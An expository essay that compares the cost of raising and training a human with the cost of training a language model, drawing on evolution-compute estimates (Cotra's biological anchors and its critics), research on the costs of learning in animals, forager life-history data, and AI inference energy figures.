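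Instinct also saves each animal time it would otherwise spend learning. Zador imagines a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If the rival's members improve only at the end of the month, each loses about 14 days' worth of adult performance. Over a million animals, the loss is about 39,000 years. Evolution had to find the first species' instinct only once, and every later member inherits it.

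Evolution can prepare an animal only for things that stay the same for many generations. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Many abilities combine inheritance and learning. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the map's contents depend on where the rat has been. We therefore can't cleanly divide the cost of finding its way home between the rat and its ancestors.

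### Is pretraining like evolution?

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, discussed this comparison with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 (Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*). He gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth. He called pretraining "crappy evolution," meaning a practical way to give a network a good starting point. But he was wary of taking the comparison further, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, and nothing in nature came about that way.

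Patel objected that evolution gives us a method for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining fills the network with facts but also teaches it to solve problems and pick up new patterns from a prompt. He suspected that the facts may even hold models back. If pretraining does both, only part of its compute corresponds to evolution, but nobody knows how to separate that part from the rest.

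Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubted that people have any equivalent of pretraining (Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*). He said that evolution has given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible," and that this probably explains a lot about sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent vision. People also learn mathematics and programming well, even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. Sutskever concluded that people may have a better general method of learning.

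Even if that is right, people may have inherited the method, so evolution could still count in the comparison. How it counts would depend on the rule used. Chollet's ratio counts built-in knowledge against a learner, but not built-in methods of learning. Under that rule, the zebra would get little credit for intelligence from its built-in ability to run, while a student who learns algebra quickly would get full credit for the inherited method.

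### How much fits in a genome?

The case against charging is that evolution hands over very little. Leaving aside the egg cell, a child inherits only a genome of about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel put it at three gigabytes, which is the size of a file that uses a whole byte for each letter.)

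The human genome is far too small to describe a brain connection by connection. Zador counts about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying the neuron each connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. The full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By the same method, a small worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections would need only about 58,000 bits, so its genome has room for all of its wiring.

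The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a plan of the finished brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects it is useful, because short, general rules are more likely to work in new situations. The limit isn't fixed, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

If we charge minds for the amount of information they start with, we charge a newborn human less than a trained model. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, 21 times as much as a human genome, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

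A small amount of information can take a lot of work to find, like the combination of a safe. Charging for information means measuring how much information a child inherits, while charging for search means measuring the work evolution did to find it.

### Cotra's estimates

The best-known estimate of that work comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that the foundation asked Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra looked for clues to how much computing it would take to train such a system. Epoch AI's summary lists two of them as the computing a human brain does while it matures and the computing all nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

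For one human life, Cotra assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach its peak:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and the computing each one does:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The typical animal in this calculation is about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the reasoning that small animals are so numerous that their assumed total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second is slightly more than the roughly 7 × 10²⁴ that the brains of all 7 billion humans would do. All the figures are very rough, and since a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, rounding alone could change the answer threefold.

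These estimates give opposite rankings for the two kinds of charge:

| | Newborn child | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | 0.75 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Computing spent to find it | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Computing per bit | 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP | 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP |

Training Llama 3 8B took about as much computing as Cotra estimates for one human life. Counting all of evolution toward a single child would add about 10¹⁷ times as much computing as that training.

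### Later estimates of evolution's computing

Sempere's concern was that Cotra had counted brains but not the world they lived in. Anyone who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have to simulate an environment too. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms and worked out what they would do to the total:

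| What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of animal brains | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, plus a world as detailed as the game Minecraft or a simulation of the atmosphere | Still about 10⁴¹ |
| Energy available to life, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy available to life, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same approach, starting from Landauer's minimum | 10⁴⁵ |
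| A simulation of every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

The simulated atmosphere adds only about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. The estimate of 10⁴⁵ comes from the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who calculated how many bits the solar energy reaching the Earth could erase at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. Erdil then lowered the answer by about 11 powers of ten, because real organisms are much less efficient and most sunlight never reaches a living thing. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of human brains and bodies instead and got a result close to Cotra's. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but with adjustments this large it could easily be a coincidence.

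Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish between the computation evolution actually used and the computation people would need to repeat it. Counting the computation that went into a human mind requires the first figure. Simulating the Earth's weather counts only toward the second, because the weather itself didn't use any FLOP.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to using biology for such forecasts at all. In one of the essay's partly imaginary conversations, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that a brain does about 10 trillion operations per second and predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when he expects computers to be that fast. In another, set around 2006, someone says that Moravec counted only the computing needed to run a brain and forgot the computing needed to create one. This person adds up all the computing that brains did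 before modern humans appeared, gets about 10⁴³ operations, and concludes that AI is a long way off.

Yudkowsky agrees that Moravec left out a cost, but thinks that adding it doesn't fix the forecast. People building AI work so differently from evolution that we can learn very little about the cost of one process from the cost of the other. AI also needs less computing as people learn more about how to make it.

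Cotra's defenders replied that the estimates were not meant to give an exact answer. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits. Evolution can serve as a rough upper limit even if engineers work very differently, because engineers with enough computing to repeat evolution could in principle do so, and would use another method only if it needed less computing. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10% in the forecast.

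According to Astral Codex Ten's review, when Yudkowsky was pressed for an estimate based on biology, he said training would take somewhere between the computation used in a human childhood and that used by evolution. With Cotra's figures, that range is 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which rules out very little.

The forecast was too slow. It centered on the 2050s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved the date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to better training methods. Cotra had expected them to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the actual figure was about 3. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that software forecasts made that January already looked much too conservative.

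None of this changes the estimate of how much computing evolution did, but it does support Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. If methods improve threefold every year, then after six years the same result takes about 1/700 as much computing. The 10⁴¹ FLOP is what one very wasteful search used, so we can't infer from it how much computing producing a mind requires.

### Sharing evolution among 100 billion people

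Charging the whole 10⁴¹ FLOP to every child would count the same search over and over. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever been born, so an equal share is

10⁴¹ / 10¹¹ = 10³⁰ FLOP per person.

That is a million times the 10²⁴ FLOP of one person's lifetime. If this were the right amount to count, people's own learning would barely affect the total.

However, the 10⁴¹ FLOP includes all the computing that animals' brains did, and they did most of it to stay alive. AlphaZero played its practice games only to train, whereas a worm looking for food was using its brain for its own benefit and took part in evolution incidentally. If we have already charged the worm for that computing, charging its descendants for it as well counts it twice.

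Cotra's total is the sum of the computation done by animals' brains over their lives, and it includes none done by natural selection itself. Suppose the average animal lived for 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Then 10¹⁶ seconds is enough for 10¹⁰ generations of 10²¹ animals, or 10³¹ animals altogether. Dividing the total equally among them gives each animal 10¹⁰ FLOP, which is what a brain doing 10⁴ FLOP per second does in 12 days. Each animal's share would also equal its brain's lifetime computation if we assumed a different lifespan.

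The share of evolution's computing charged to people need not be zero, because their ancestors' lives produced both the benefits of living and a better genome. Environmental accountants face the same problem when they divide a cow's impact between milk and beef. They can divide it by price or weight, but biology has no equivalent measure. If we assigned a millionth of the computing to the search for better genomes, each person's share would fall from 10³⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the computing in one life.

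Evolution also produced every other species. Most of the worms in Cotra's estimate had descendants that are still worms. The line that led to humans separated from the ancestors of gorillas only about 10 million years ago, so we could charge humans only for the computation since then. Suppose an average of 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at a time, each with a brain that did 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a generous figure for an ape. Over 10 million years, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ seconds, their brains would have done about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

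| What people are charged for | Share per person | Compared with one life |
|---|---|---|
| All brains since the first neurons | 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,000,000 times |
| A millionth of that | 10²⁴ FLOP | The same |
| Only the human line since it split from gorillas | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | About a third |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The narrowest boundary that still includes any evolution probably counts too little, because people also use the eyes, nerves and memory that their earlier ancestors evolved. A fair human share of that earlier evolution would be above zero, but the total would have to be split among a huge number of species.

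The number of people isn't final either. If another 900 billion are born, everyone's share falls to a tenth of what it is now, including the shares of people who died long ago. For decisions about the future, the charge is zero, because one more birth adds nothing to past evolution.

### How many words does a child need?

People most often bring up evolution, whether for or against the child, when they compare how much data children and language models learn from. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, sets a limit of 100 million words, which is near the top of the range for what a child hears by the age of about 13. Llama 3, a model from 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times the child's 100 million, and some later models have trained on more.

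Zador makes a similar comparison for pictures. One system that answers questions about images learned from more than 10 million labeled examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night.

Counting inherited information as part of the child's training data closes little of the gap with Llama 3. At about six bytes per word, the child's 100 million words take up 0.6 gigabytes. The whole genome adds 0.75 gigabytes, even if we pretend that all of it is about language. Llama 3's training text takes up about 67,000 gigabytes, which is still about 50,000 times the child's total.

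Including the search gives a similar result if we divide it among everyone ever born. Suppose each of those 10¹¹ people heard 100 million words, though many died too young to hear that many. Together they heard 10¹⁹ words, nearly a million times as many as Llama 3 read. If we counted all of those words toward one child's total, the model would be by far the more efficient learner. But if we divide them equally, each person's share is 100 million words, which only doubles the child's total. Llama 3's total is again more than 50,000 times the child's.

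If we count evolution as part of a child's training, then to be consistent we also have to count it as part of the model's. People wrote most of the model's training text, and they had evolved brains, parents and childhoods too.

A better explanation for part of the gap is that children don't learn only from words. Suppose a child's eyes send the brain a megabyte per second for 14 hours a day. By age 13, that adds up to about 240,000 gigabytes, more than three times the size of Llama 3's training text. Much of this data is repetitive, though, and blind children also learn to talk.

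The model's reading also gives it broader knowledge than a child has. It knows something about almost every subject in many languages, while Sutskever notes that a 15-year-old knows much less but understands it more deeply. The model also doesn't remember everything it reads. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has room for only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. If we counted what this model keeps instead of what it reads, the total would be 140 gigabytes instead of tens of thousands.

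### Planets where evolution failed

All these estimates rely on one case in which evolution produced intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a 2012 argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who study the future of AI, that this case may be misleading evidence. Suppose evolution produces intelligent beings on half of all suitable planets, or on only one in a billion. Either way, any beings who look back at their own history will find that evolution succeeded, because nobody exists to look back on the planets where it failed. We therefore can't infer from our own existence how lucky we were.

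This is the problem of failed training runs on a much larger scale. If one planet in a million succeeds and each attempt takes 10⁴¹ FLOP, a success takes 10⁴⁷ FLOP on average.

One way to estimate the luck involved is to assume that evolution had to complete several "hard steps," each unlikely to happen in the time available. Robin Hanson's model gives an estimate of about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and roughly one civilization that spreads through space for every 10²⁰ planets. Repeating evolution on 10²⁰ simulated planets would take 10⁶¹ FLOP. One long run would take far less compute than many short ones, because it can build on the steps it has already completed. With six hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly with the sixth power of the time, so running a single planet about 2,000 times as long would make up for odds of one in 10²⁰ and take about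 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

Erdil concluded from considerations like these that the correction is at most about six powers of ten. It could also be zero. If hard steps are evenly spaced on average, the last one happened around 300 million years ago, but Erdil argues that the abilities behind human intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years. On that argument, they appeared too quickly to be another hard step. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that the answer depends heavily on Hanson's model.

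The correction for failed evolution elsewhere matters to someone who wants to repeat evolution and needs to know how many attempts to plan for, but it doesn't add to the training cost of a person on Earth. A company pays for its own failed runs and learns from them, whereas no animal on Earth put resources into evolution elsewhere or gained anything from its failures.

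## What does it cost an animal to grow up and learn?

However much of its ancestors' costs we count towards an animal's total, its own growth and learning also take food and time. Biologists study these costs partly to explain why most animals learn only moderately well, although learning is generally useful. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* discusses the hypothesis that the costs of better learning would outweigh its benefits.

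### Two costs of learning

The standing cost of learning is the cost of being able to learn, even if the animal never does. It includes growing the parts of the brain involved and supplying them with energy. The operating cost arises each time the animal learns something, such as the energy it uses to process and store the information. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) also mentions the cost of being naive, which covers a beginner's mistakes and lost time. Bees incur this cost when they first meet a complicated flower.

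Growing a brain is a one-time cost, but a brain also needs food every day, so part of the standing cost works like rent. The operating cost comes once for each thing learned, and the animal may then use that knowledge a thousand times. If an animal lives T days, learns k things and uses them n times in all, its total cost is

G + uT + sk + cn,

where G is the cost of growing the brain, u its upkeep per day, s the operating cost of learning one thing and c the cost of each use. A longer life with more uses spreads G more thinly. It does nothing for the upkeep per use, which depends on how often the animal uses what it knows.

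### Fruit flies bred to learn

Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They gave the flies orange and pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, and added bitter quinine to one of the two. Hours later they offered both jellies without quinine, and favored for breeding the flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. Within 20 generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than unselected flies.

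In 2003 they reported that larvae from the selected lines competed less well than larvae from unselected lines, even though the competition didn't require learning.

To measure the operating cost of learning, Mery and Kawecki took five selected and five unselected lines and put 50 males and 50 females from each line in a cage. On the first day, the pineapple jelly was bitter with quinine for three hours, and on the second day the orange jelly was. They ran this two-day cycle 12 times and counted the eggs that the flies laid on clean jelly after each lesson. They kept other flies from the same lines in the same way, but without quinine. All the flies got food poor enough to stress them mildly, because costs are easier to detect when animals have few spare resources.

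The lessons did not change how many eggs the unselected flies laid. From about the twelfth day, the selected flies that had lessons laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with selected flies that had none. Both kinds of line got the same quinine, so the drop seems to come from learning rather than the bitter food.

The result is less solid than it looks. Only two of the five selected lines showed a clear decline, and one showed none. In the last six days, the lines that still learned best had lost the most eggs, but that correlation of −0.93 rests on only five lines. The cause is also uncertain. Flies that had learned to distrust both fruits may have held their eggs back, in which case the loss came from confusion rather than energy use.

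Storing memories may also burden an animal. *A Cost of Long-Term Memory in Drosophila* (2005), by the same two researchers, reported that flies trained to form long-term memories coped worse with extreme dryness. A less stable kind of memory, which flies can form without making new proteins, had no such effect.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning lived about 15% shorter lives than unselected flies. They also found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that had adapted to a poor diet over many generations also became worse learners.

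The evidence from other species is mixed. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as ordinary wasps, carried as much fat and produced as many eggs. The only sign of a standing cost was that their learning ability declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it. These wasps lived in comfortable conditions, which may have hidden a cost that would appear in hungry wasps.

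*The quick are the dead* reviews similar experiments. Worms bred to learn smells survived less well but fathered more offspring, and guppies bred for large brains tended to have fewer young but survived better among predators. In the paper's own study of pheasants released into the wild, the birds slowest to reverse a learned association lived longest. This could be because quick learning somehow harms survival, or because old habits help a pheasant survive.

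### Feeding a growing brain

No one can breed people for learning, but researchers can measure what their brains consume. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined existing brain scans to work out how much glucose the brain takes up from birth to adulthood. They compared this with the energy the whole body uses at rest. The figures for other animals and for adults in this table come from *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*:

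| | Brain's energy use compared with the body's at rest |
|---|---|
| Most mammals | 3–4% |
| Monkeys and apes | About 8% |
| Human adults | 20–25% |
| Newborn boys and girls | 53% and 60% |
| Boys and girls at the childhood peak | 66% and 65% |

Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) places the peak in the brain's share of the body's energy use at about age four. Older estimates had put it at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body.

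At its peak, a child's brain uses the equivalent of about 43% of all the energy the child needs in a day, including energy for play and growth. If a four-year-old needs 1,300 calories (kilocalories) a day, the brain accounts for about 560. An adult whose body uses 1,500 calories a day at rest uses about 340 of them on the brain. The difference of 220 calories is a very crude estimate of the extra energy a brain uses for growing and learning. The estimate can only be crude because a child's brain learns and runs at the same time on the same sugar.

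Kuzawa and colleagues found that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most glucose, and grow faster again as that use falls. This fits the idea that children delay growing their bodies to leave enough energy for their brains, though growth and glucose use could both change with age without one causing the other.

### Twenty years in debt

In *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (2000), Kaplan, Hill and colleagues compared how much food people of different ages ate and produced in three foraging societies: the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Hadza of Tanzania. Children in all three ate more than they produced until at least their mid-teens, so other people had to provide the rest of their food.

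Kaplan and Robson (2002) report in *The emergence of humans* that human foragers eat more food than they produce for about the first 20 years of life, with the largest shortfall at about age 14. Their surplus peaks at about 1,750 calories a day, around age 45. A chimpanzee finds nearly all its own food from about age five, and a female's surplus peaks at only about 250 calories a day.

By age 15, human foragers have eaten 22% of the food they can expect to eat in their lives and produced 4% of what they can expect to produce. For chimpanzees, the figures are 43% and 40%.

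Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference by what people eat. Chimpanzees get about 95% of their diet by picking things up or plucking them, while foragers get 8% that way. Foragers hunt about 60% of their food and dig, crack or otherwise extract most of the rest. These skills take years to learn. In the 1980s, Ache men brought home the most meat per hour in their mid-30s, and 20-year-olds brought home a quarter as much. Hiwi women got steadily better at finding roots until they were at least 35.

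Strength, skill and knowledge have been called "embodied capital." Like a machine in a factory, embodied capital takes a lot to build, then yields large returns over many years of use. From age 18 until death, Ache men could expect to produce about 21.6 million calories more than they ate. Ache women produced about 0.9 million fewer than they ate, but they also cared for children and processed food.

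### How long should childhood last?

Long training is worthwhile only if the animal lives long enough to use it, so the theory predicts that long childhoods and long lives evolve together. Kaplan and colleagues set this out in a mathematical model. In its simplest form, it assumes that an animal spends t years developing and then produces P(t) a year. If its chance of dying is m per year throughout, its expected lifetime production is

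e^(−mt) × P(t) × 1/m.

The first factor is the chance of surviving to adulthood, and the last is the average length of adult life. Another year of development raises P(t) but lowers the chance that the animal survives to use it. Lifetime production is highest when the percentage gain in P(t) from one more year equals the percentage risk of dying in that year.

Suppose that doubling the time spent developing raises yearly production by 15%, so that P(t) grows as t to the power 0.2. An extra year of development then raises production by a fraction of about 0.2/t, and the best t is 0.2/m, where m is the yearly death rate. Kaplan and colleagues give minimum death rates of about 1% a year for foragers and 3.5% for chimpanzees. At 1%, the best length of development is 20 years, and at 3.5% it is less than six. The curve is invented, but it shows how strongly the return on training depends on survival.

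In the full model, animals can also spend energy on staying alive. An animal that has invested a lot in its skills has more to lose by dying, so it benefits from spending more energy on safety. That in turn makes longer training worthwhile.

A rough account in calories gives a similar result. Suppose a child consumes an average of 1,000 calories a day more than it produces for 20 years, a total deficit of 7.3 million, and then produces an average surplus of 1,000 a day as an adult. The adult makes up the deficit by age 40. But about four in ten forager children die before 15, and the calories they used count toward the total, just as a company's failed training runs do. If each of these children used a million calories, each survivor has to make up another 0.7 million, which takes until about age 42.

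At age 15, foragers live another 39 years on average, to about 54, which leaves 12 years of surplus after they make up their calorie deficit. Chimpanzees at 15 live only another 15 years, and 65% of their young die before reaching that age. If humans died at those rates, each survivor would have a deficit of about 9.2 million calories and would make up only about 3.7 million of it by age 30. Kaplan and Robson also concluded, from actual food records, that people who produced food on a human schedule but died at chimpanzee rates would eat more than they produced.

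Adults give most of their surplus food to the next generation rather than back to the people who fed them, so each generation supplies the energy for training its successors.

### Does hunting really take that long to learn?

One criticism of the theory is that it may reverse cause and effect. Supporters of the "grandmother hypothesis" argue that humans first evolved long lives because older women helped to feed their grandchildren. Species with long lives tend to mature late, so on this view growing up slowly gives children time to learn but didn't evolve for that purpose. Kaplan and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why men also live long, or why humans evolved a brain that uses so much energy.

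Learning is also hard to separate from growing. *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* gives the example of mongongo nuts, which children can't practice cracking until they are strong and coordinated enough. Some skills also have to be learned in order, since a child must learn to climb before collecting honey from a tree. If a 12-year-old hunts badly because of weak arms, the years until adulthood are partly time for building a body, which even an animal with perfect instincts would need.

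Newer records suggest the debt is smaller than Kaplan and colleagues thought. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) describes a study of about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. Skill rose faster in youth than the original theory assumed, peaked in the early 30s and then stayed fairly level. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, people had acquired most skills by age 20, though they and their neighbors rated their food production as improving into their 40s.

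Children also find more food than the early figures implied. When researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips, the children often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. Records of food brought back to camp leave out whatever children eat on the way. In 28 societies, children reached adult levels of fruit and shellfish collecting by adolescence, but took longer to reach them for roots and game.

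If children's own foraging halves the daily deficit in the example to 500 calories, the total deficit falls to about 4.3 million calories, and an adult makes it up by about age 32. With chimpanzee death rates, the total would be 5.5 million calories per survivor, and each survivor would make up only 3.7 million. The theory's main conclusion holds in this example, but by a smaller margin.

Hagen simulated forager families, varying the rate of learning and the age at which mothers had their last child. When children contributed no food, the simulated population as a whole ate more than it produced. Even when children did contribute, young parents usually went through years of deficit and needed help. If mothers kept having children until 60, older parents were still feeding their own children and had little food to spare. Hagen suggests that menopause may have evolved partly for this reason.

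The simulation doesn't settle who gives food to whom, so it fits the grandmother hypothesis as well as it fits embodied capital. Hagen also points out that children can gather a lot only if their group camps in the right place, and that older people know best where to go. Some of the food a child gathers therefore depends on what a grandparent learned.

### Ready at birth or helpless

Some animals do most of their developing before they are born or hatch. A mare carries her foal for about 11 months, and the foal walks within hours of birth. A quail egg is large and rich, which allows the chick to leave the nest and peck up its own food soon after hatching. A parrot chick, by contrast, hatches blind and almost naked from an egg that is small for its mother's size, and its parents feed it for weeks or months.

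Quail and foals use most of the resources needed to raise them before hatching or birth, and parrots use most of theirs afterward. The timing matters when many young die. Suppose that raising a quail or a parrot takes 100 units of food. Quail parents use 80 before hatching and 20 after, while parrot parents use 20 before and 80 after. If half of all chicks die just after hatching, each surviving quail takes 180 units, because its parents also used 80 on the chick that died. Each surviving parrot takes 120. But parrot chicks are helpless, which makes them easy prey. If nine in ten died just after hatching, each survivor would take 280 units.

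Birds that hatch helpless tend to have larger brains as adults. Kaplan and Robson report that how helpless a bird is at hatching is the best predictor of its brain size relative to its body. Parrots get much of their food by extracting it, have large brains for birds and live long. Quail have smaller brains and much shorter lives. This matches the theory of embodied capital, with parrots corresponding to humans and quail to animals with little to learn.

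Mammals fit the pattern less well. Mice are born blind and naked, yet they have small brains and rarely live long in the wild. Being helpless at birth gives an animal more time to learn under its parents' care, but it may also just result from a short pregnancy and a large litter.

Raising a human takes a lot from the mother, both before and after birth. A newborn weighs about 3 kilograms, compared with about 2 for a chimpanzee, and can do very little for itself. Its brain then keeps developing for much longer than a monkey's. In macaques, the fatty coating that speeds up nerve signals is largely complete by three and a half years, while in humans it takes at least 12. Kaplan and Robson suggest that a baby may be clumsy partly because the ability to learn leaves less room for ready-made routines.

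### When is instinct cheaper?

Zador's example of two imaginary species showed how much learning time an instinct can save. But until natural selection produces the right instinct, animals with the wrong one lose food and offspring. The right instinct then has to save learning time for long enough to make up for those losses.

Suppose an animal has to know which berries are good to eat. One that learns loses 5 units of food over its life, a standing cost of 3 plus an operating cost of 2. One with the right instinct loses nothing, and one with the wrong instinct loses 20. Whenever the berries change, selection takes 50 generations to replace the old instinct, and for simplicity we assume that all animals relying on instinct have the wrong one until then.

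Each change therefore costs 50 × 20, or 1,000 units, for every animal alive at a time. Learning costs 5 per generation, so the break-even count is 1,000/5, or 200 generations:

| Generations between changes | Instinct, average cost per animal | Learning, cost per animal | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | Learning |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Instinct |

If the animal already needs a brain that can learn, for example to find its way home, learning about berries doesn't add to the standing cost. It adds only 2 units, and instinct has the lower total cost only if the berries stay the same for more than 500 generations. An animal that already learns many things can therefore benefit from learning one more, even if that thing rarely changes.

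Very rapid change can favor a fixed habit again. Suppose the good and bad berries swap repeatedly within a single life. An animal that always eats the same kind is right half the time and loses 10 units. A learner that has to learn four times loses 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 units, so the fixed habit does slightly better. The flies that had to reverse their preference every day were in a similar position.

### How learning can turn into instinct

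Learning can also help evolution find an instinct. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this with a simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated animal has a brain with 20 connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting them is useful. Without learning, an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor any animal over another until one happens to inherit all 20.

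In the simulation, each connection has a gene that sets it correctly, sets it wrongly or leaves it open. An animal can try random settings for its open connections up to 1,000 times, stopping if it finds the right combination. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it is likely to have. In the first generation, half the genes leave their connection open and a quarter set it wrongly. About one animal in 315 has no wrong genes, so about three in a population of 1,000 could succeed by learning.

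Offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but they do inherit the genes that made it possible to learn. Wrong genes soon disappeared from the population, and correct genes became more common. Many open genes remained, however. Hinton and Nowlan's scoring formula explains why. An animal's score is 1 plus 0.019 for each unused try, which gives these averages for animals with no wrong genes:

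| Open connections | Average tries needed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024, more than the limit | About 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | None | 20 |

An animal's score more than doubles when its open connections drop from ten to five, but rises only 3% more when the last five are closed. An animal with so little left to learn learns quickly, so a full instinct is hardly better and selection favors it only weakly.

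Giles Mayley examined this last step in *Landscapes, Learning Costs, and Genetic Assimilation* (1996). Genetic assimilation happens when a trait that animals once had to learn becomes inborn. Mayley argued that it depends on the cost of learning. If tries didn't reduce fitness, an animal with five open connections would do just as well as one with none, and selection wouldn't favor either. If each try reduced fitness ten times as much as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the same five connections would lower it by about 6 points out of 20, and instinct would have a large advantage.

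A high learning cost isn't enough to make a learned skill inborn. Mayley added that small changes in behavior must correspond to small changes in genes. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation meets this condition, because changing one gene sets one open connection and halves the remaining tries. If an inborn version of a skill needed 50 new genes at once, and none of them helped without the others, every generation would probably still have to learn it, however high the cost.

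## Does a person or a model use less energy?

In an interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman said that training a human takes a lot of energy. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that the interviewer had mentioned a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times. Altman replied that people talk about the energy used to train a model but forget that training a person takes about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of "the 100 billion people that have ever lived" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, 2026).

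Altman said the fair way to compare AI with a human is to ask "how much energy does it take once a model is trained" to answer a question (full exchange in The American Bazaar). He thought AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

Altman named two enormous one-time uses of energy, a person's upbringing and human evolution, and then proposed a rule that counts neither. The rule makes sense as a reply to people who count a model's training but forget a person's upbringing, because a consistent comparison includes both or leaves out both. But a comparison that leaves out both can't count the 20 years of food against the person. Evolution's share could be anything from nothing to a million lifetimes of computing, depending on where the boundary is drawn, so the comparisons here leave it out.

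### What a model's answer takes

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate that a query to a leading model takes a median of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh), with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When the model's reasoning is about 15 times the usual length, the median rises to 3.91 Wh. Google has reported a median of 0.24 Wh for its Gemini models, and Altman gave 0.34 Wh as ChatGPT's average in 2025. A phone battery holds roughly 15 Wh, so a typical query uses about 2% of a charge.

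Multiplying the median energy per request by the number of requests underestimates total use when a few requests use much more than the rest. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modeled a mix of requests with a median of 0.30 Wh and a mean of 0.80 Wh. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity. Ordinary chat averaged 0.26 Wh per request, reasoning 1.6 Wh, and the hardest problem solving 5.5 Wh. These figures are calculations for plausible models and chips, not measurements, and they exclude training.

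Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, July 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

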